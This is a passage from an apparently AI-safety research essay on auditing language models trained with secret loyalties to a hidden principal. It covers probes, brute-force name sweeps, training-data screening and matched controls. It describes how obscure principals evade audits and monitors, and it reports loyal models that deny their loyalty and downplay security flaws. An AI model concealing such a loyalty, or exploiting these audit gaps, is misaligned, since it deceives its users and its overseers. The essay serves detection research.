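The failed transfer counts against a shared pattern, because a probe trained on loyalty to one principal should work at least partly on another if ℓ is large. But a probe has no reason to look for the shared part when the part specific to a name is easier to detect. Suppose ℓ has length 1, each n(N) has length 3, these parts all point in unrelated directions, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on principal A would follow ℓ + n(A), whose length is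 √10, or about 3.16. On A itself, that length is also the gap between the average loyal and control scores. On principal B, only ℓ helps, and the gap falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32. With normally distributed scores,

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.99 for A and 0.59 for B. In a small experiment, 0.59 could easily look like no transfer at all, although I built a common loyal pattern into the example.

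Separate training runs can also produce different directions for the same thing. When Wang and colleagues retrained vectors for the same function from different random starting points, the vectors had little in common, though they served the same purpose. Two models trained separately to serve the *same* principal might therefore not share a direction either. Comparing such a pair would give a baseline for judging whether a probe transfers between principals. If a probe failed even on that pair, its failure on a different principal would be very weak evidence about how models represent loyalty.

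The LoyalLens models may also have lacked the kind of loyalty that an open slot for a name requires, since their preference for the principal didn't grow with the stakes. If the two models only favored different names, they might have no pattern of service in common. A larger model with a retainer's loyalty could give a different result.

The ten models in xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* are better designed to separate the hypotheses. Four of the principals are countries, two are companies and two are political movements, and each loyal model has a matched control. xero91 added the second company and the second movement to test whether a probe transfers within a category. Transfer across all ten would be evidence for an open slot, while transfer only between similar principals would be evidence for loyalty to categories. The description published with the models covers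 how they behave, but not how well the probes transferred.

The ten models form 45 pairs, but only eight of these are within a category, and six of those eight are pairs of countries. A finding that loyalties transfer within categories could therefore be mostly about countries. Like LoyalLens, this is a small hackathon project, and it uses a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

Researchers could better use the ten models to find a common pattern by training a probe on nine of them together and testing it on the tenth. Averaging over nine principals shrinks the parts specific to their names. In the example above, the averaged name part would have length 1 instead of 3, and the AUROC on a new principal would rise from 0.59 to about 0.69. That would still be far from reliable detection, but easier to distinguish from chance.

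All ten principals are real, so an invented one would have to be added as a separate test case. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) takes a similar precaution for links within a prompt, estimating the tags on half of the names and testing them on the other half. For loyalties, researchers could estimate ℓ from the ten real principals, then add it to an ordinary model that had learned about the invented pipefitters' union but had not been trained to favour it. If the model began to favour whichever organisation a prompt mentioned, ℓ would be a general tendency to promote organisations. If the model favoured the union only after the researchers also supplied a representation of the union as its master, ℓ would have a slot for the master's identity, and a name absent from pretraining would have filled it.

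## What an obscure principal changes for audits and data screening

Researchers who build a loyal model know whom it serves, so they can aim their probes and test questions at that name. An auditor who receives a finished model doesn't know whether it has a loyalty, or to whom. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that the auditor still has an advantage, because the list of plausible principals is finite. It includes governments, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist groups and AI labs. An auditor can write tests for each, starting with the most dangerous.

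Kwon doesn't claim this makes detection easy. Checking a suspected loyalty takes tests in many settings and some way to tell favouritism from noise, whereas a suspected trigger can be checked with one run of the model. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes the same argument with a shorter list: lab employees, government officials and others in the supply chain.

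Both lists are really lists of people who could carry out the attack. If a stock loyal character can be attached to any name, the principal could be a private person, a shell company or an alias that appears on neither list.

One reply is that an attacker still needs access to the model and a motive for using it. *AI Integrity* sorts the possible attackers into nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. A developer should be able to list the employees and suppliers who can alter its training data or weights, even if it can't list everyone they might want to help. It could also ask them to declare outside business interests, as banks often do with their staff. Declarations wouldn't catch a determined liar, but they would add many spouses and small companies to the list of possible principals.

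Obscure principals also give a loyal model less power to use. The schemer essay points out that a loyal AI can draw on its principal's money, office and contacts, and the pipefitters' union has few of these. A model loyal to the union might steer a contract to it but would be of little use in a coup. However, an obscure name may be an alias for someone powerful.

Some checks don't need a list of names. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes comparing models from different companies, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. If three models advise a shipyard and only one keeps bringing up the Birmingham pipefitters, the auditor has a name to investigate. According to the essay, however, it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable models to check its model against.

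### How much the name is worth to an auditor

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured what auditors gain from knowing the principal. Lamerton and Roger tried five static techniques, which use prompts that don't adapt to the model's answers. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the start of its reply, wrote the start of its private notes, prompted it outside the usual chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation.

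When auditors did not know the principal, no technique produced a confirmed detection of the loyalty in 3,150 replies from seven loyal models. For a third of those replies, the auditors knew exactly which condition activated the loyalty, but not whom it served. When they knew the principal's name, they detected the loyalty in 29 of 600 replies from the four main models. The best combination of model and technique succeeded in 5 of 30 replies.

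Part of that improvement may come from the scoring. A reply counted only if it identified the politician, the condition and the behaviour, and auditors who knew the politician could put the name in the question. Having the name can't explain all of the improvement, though, because untrained models given the same prompts produced no confirmed detections.

These techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know whom the model was loyal to, which is the position of an auditor who has never heard of the pipefitters. Direct questions also fail to reveal the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties.

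Obscurity mainly hides loyalties that seldom appear. The model that favoured the invented company Quillory recommended it in about four out of five test prompts, so anyone who repeatedly asked for monitoring software would have noticed the name, even without suspecting Quillory beforehand.

### The cost of testing every name

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible activating condition, with something like 20 automated conversations for each. The total is

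conversations = principals × conditions × conversations per combination

Running twenty conversations for each combination of fifty principals and twenty conditions takes 20,000 conversations, and each additional principal adds 400. The table shows how the total grows with the number of conditions fixed at twenty. The last column assumes that an innocent combination looks suspicious 1% of the time.

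| Names tested | Conversations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 high-priority principals | 10,000 | 5 |
| 50 principals | 20,000 | 10 |
| 2,000 principals, including technical insiders | 800,000 | 400 |
| The same 2,000, with ten relatives or companies each | 8.8 million | 4,400 |
| A register of five million companies | 2 billion | 1 million |

A brute-force search seems affordable for the first three rows of the table, although Lamerton and Roger call it prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of possibilities. If a conversation cost a dollar, including the automated judge, testing 2,000 people would cost $800,000, which a leading AI company could afford. Repeating each of the 400 suspicious combinations 200 times to rule out false alarms would add only 80,000 conversations. Testing the company register would be too expensive at any likely price per conversation.

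A bigger problem is that an auditor may test the right politician under the right condition and still not see the loyalty. An automated auditor given both drew out the loyalty in at most half its conversations with each of the three main models, and in only 3 of 60 with three further 7B models. If the true rate is 5%, a test of twenty conversations would miss the loyalty 36% of the time.

The twenty conditions are also harder to choose for an obscure principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al.) says that a thorough evaluation must test principals in scenarios where their interests are at stake. An auditor can think of many such scenarios for a head of government. But an auditor who knows only that Marrowby sells ginger beer would probably not think to ask about a compulsory bottle deposit.

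An auditor can't count on a test of one trade union to partly cover the others, because Lamerton and Roger's main models had near-perfect principal selectivity, meaning their loyalties almost never spread to similar names. If loyalties did spread this way, the sweep could be much smaller.

### Finding the name in the training text

An auditor with access to the training data doesn't have to guess the principal's name. Kwon argues that text which teaches a loyalty must at least identify the principal and present its interests favourably. For an unknown principal like the pipefitters, the text also has to explain what they want, which gives a defender more to find.

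An obscure name is conspicuous as well. If an attacker adds m documents about a principal to a collection that already has k ordinary ones, the share of documents about that principal that the attacker planted is

m / (m + k)

Suppose m, the number of planted documents, is 250. For a soft-drink company with a million ordinary documents, the planted share is 0.025%, and nobody counting mentions would notice a change. For Marrowby, which has two ordinary documents, the planted share is over 99%. An auditor who found 252 training documents about a company with a two-page website would have reason to look into them.

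Many rare names recur innocently, for example because a developer generated thousands of practice exercises about the same imaginary shop. A count of names would therefore only produce candidates. An auditor could then add each candidate to the sweep, which would take 400 conversations per name. Lamerton and Roger didn't test such a count, so we don't know how many innocent names it would flag.

One experiment tested whether a language model could pick out the harmful training conversations. The researchers mixed the loyalty data with ordinary conversations in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of the conversations rated most concerning that came from the loyalty data.

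| Loyalty data in the mix | Rated 5 out of 5 | From the loyalty data | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6–79% |

The counts are tiny, and the intervals (calculated here by the Wilson method) overlap so much that the decline could be chance. Some decline is also expected, because a more diluted mix has fewer harmful conversations for a monitor to find. Picking at random from the last mix would give a precision of about 3%, so one correct flag in three is roughly ten times better.

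Lamerton and Roger conclude that data monitoring provides a primary line of defence, since one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That's reasonable for their data, which included encouragement of political violence. The monitor worked without the principal's name, so encouragement of the same violence on behalf of an obscure principal would presumably be just as likely to be flagged. This experiment can't show whether a monitor looking for "concerning" conversations would flag praise for a trade union or a ginger beer.

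The schemer essay cites an exercise in which auditors had to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. All three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded by finding the small part of the data that described the objective.

Outside such exercises, auditors may not have the data. Kwon thinks most frontier companies are closer to having to rely on audits of the finished model. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, which would especially help with an unknown name. A record that traces every document about Marrowby to one supplier is informative even if each document looks harmless. Kwon and co-authors warn that inspecting content alone is not enough.

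### Audits with the principal withheld

Some auditors at the Secret Loyalties Hackathon had the hard task of working without the training data or the principal's name. The organisers supplied models based on Qwen-2.5-7B and kept their principals secret. In the description of one model, *sl-organism-c-7b*, Alamerton asks participants to determine whether it has a secret loyalty and, if so, what activates the loyalty and what it does, and deliberately offers no further clues.

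One participant audited another model in the series in three stages, treating it like an employee suspected of working for someone else. The participant first asked the model directly whether it had a hidden loyalty, and it denied having one. The participant then gave it business and policy scenarios, in which it played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against disclosing them publicly. Finally, the participant gave it identical scenarios about two organisations, changing only the name. The model recommended strict scrutiny for one, but excused the other's market power and suggested ways to protect its reputation.

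The comparison of names is the most convincing part. An ordinary assistant might also advise against publicising a flaw before anyone has fixed it, so the scenarios need a baseline from an untrained Qwen model. The participant's summary doesn't include one, nor does it include rates or the principal's identity. The audit seems to have found signs of unequal treatment but not to have identified a loyalty and its conditions. The auditor also has to choose which two names to compare, so the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for forming one.

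Participants who built their own models had an easier task. For each of ten loyal models, xero91 reports the highest detection rate achieved by any black-box method, meaning one that sees only the model's outputs. These rates range from 20% to 80% and average 46%. All are multiples of 20%, so each may rest on as few as five attempts. Because they come from the best method for each model, they are also higher than a typical method's rates would be.

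### Comparing a suspected name with other names

Once an auditor has a name, it is still hard to know what counts as unusual treatment. A model that speaks warmly of the Birmingham pipefitters whenever a user asks about apprenticeships might speak warmly of any union. A matched control tests this by repeating the question with another name and keeping everything else the same, including the description of the organisation. The description matters because, in the Quillory project, a clause about one advertised feature could sway even a model with no loyalty.

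An audit for loyalty to an obscure principal needs to compare it with both similar, well-known names and invented ones. The first comparison tests whether the model favours that kind of organisation in general, and the second tests whether it tends to favour or distrust names it doesn't recognise. In *Incumbent Advantage*, ordinary models never recommended a fictional skincare brand over a real one, so a planted preference for an unknown company could look like neutrality beside a famous competitor and become obvious only beside invented ones.

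| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pipefitters do better than known and invented unions | Favouritism toward the pipefitters |
| The pipefitters and known unions do better than invented ones | A preference for names the model recognises |
| The pipefitters and invented unions do better than known ones | A preference for unfamiliar names, or a poor opinion of the known unions |
| All do equally well | No special treatment, or loyalty to unions in general |

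The last row is a trap, because a loyalty to the whole category raises every union's score and leaves no difference to find. Adding a bank or a charity to the comparison helps, and so does putting the same questions to a version of the model from before the suspected training. The auditor can then calculate

effect = (suspect − controls) in the audited model − (suspect − controls) in the earlier model

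Suppose the audited model rates the pipefitters' grant application 7.4 out of 10 and the other unions' applications 5.9 on average, while the earlier version gave 6.1 and 5.8. The gap grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points, so the effect is 1.2 points. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any advantage the name already had. To detect loyalty to unions in general, the auditor would treat the unions as the suspect and use the banks and charities as controls.

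Lamerton and Roger's smallest model gave loyal-looking replies more often before the loyalty training than after it, which shows why the earlier model is useful to have. Comparing names worked better. On the 7B model, the static techniques elicited loyalty in 9 of 50 replies for the real principal and in at most 4 of 50 for any of four other politicians.

With samples that small, 9 against 4 could easily be luck, though the real principal is less likely to come out ahead of all four by chance. An auditor should use several names of each kind, both for this reason and because any single name may be a bad choice. In the model trained without contrasting cases, the loyalty appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one other politician. An auditor who used only that politician as a control might have concluded that the model treated everyone much the same.
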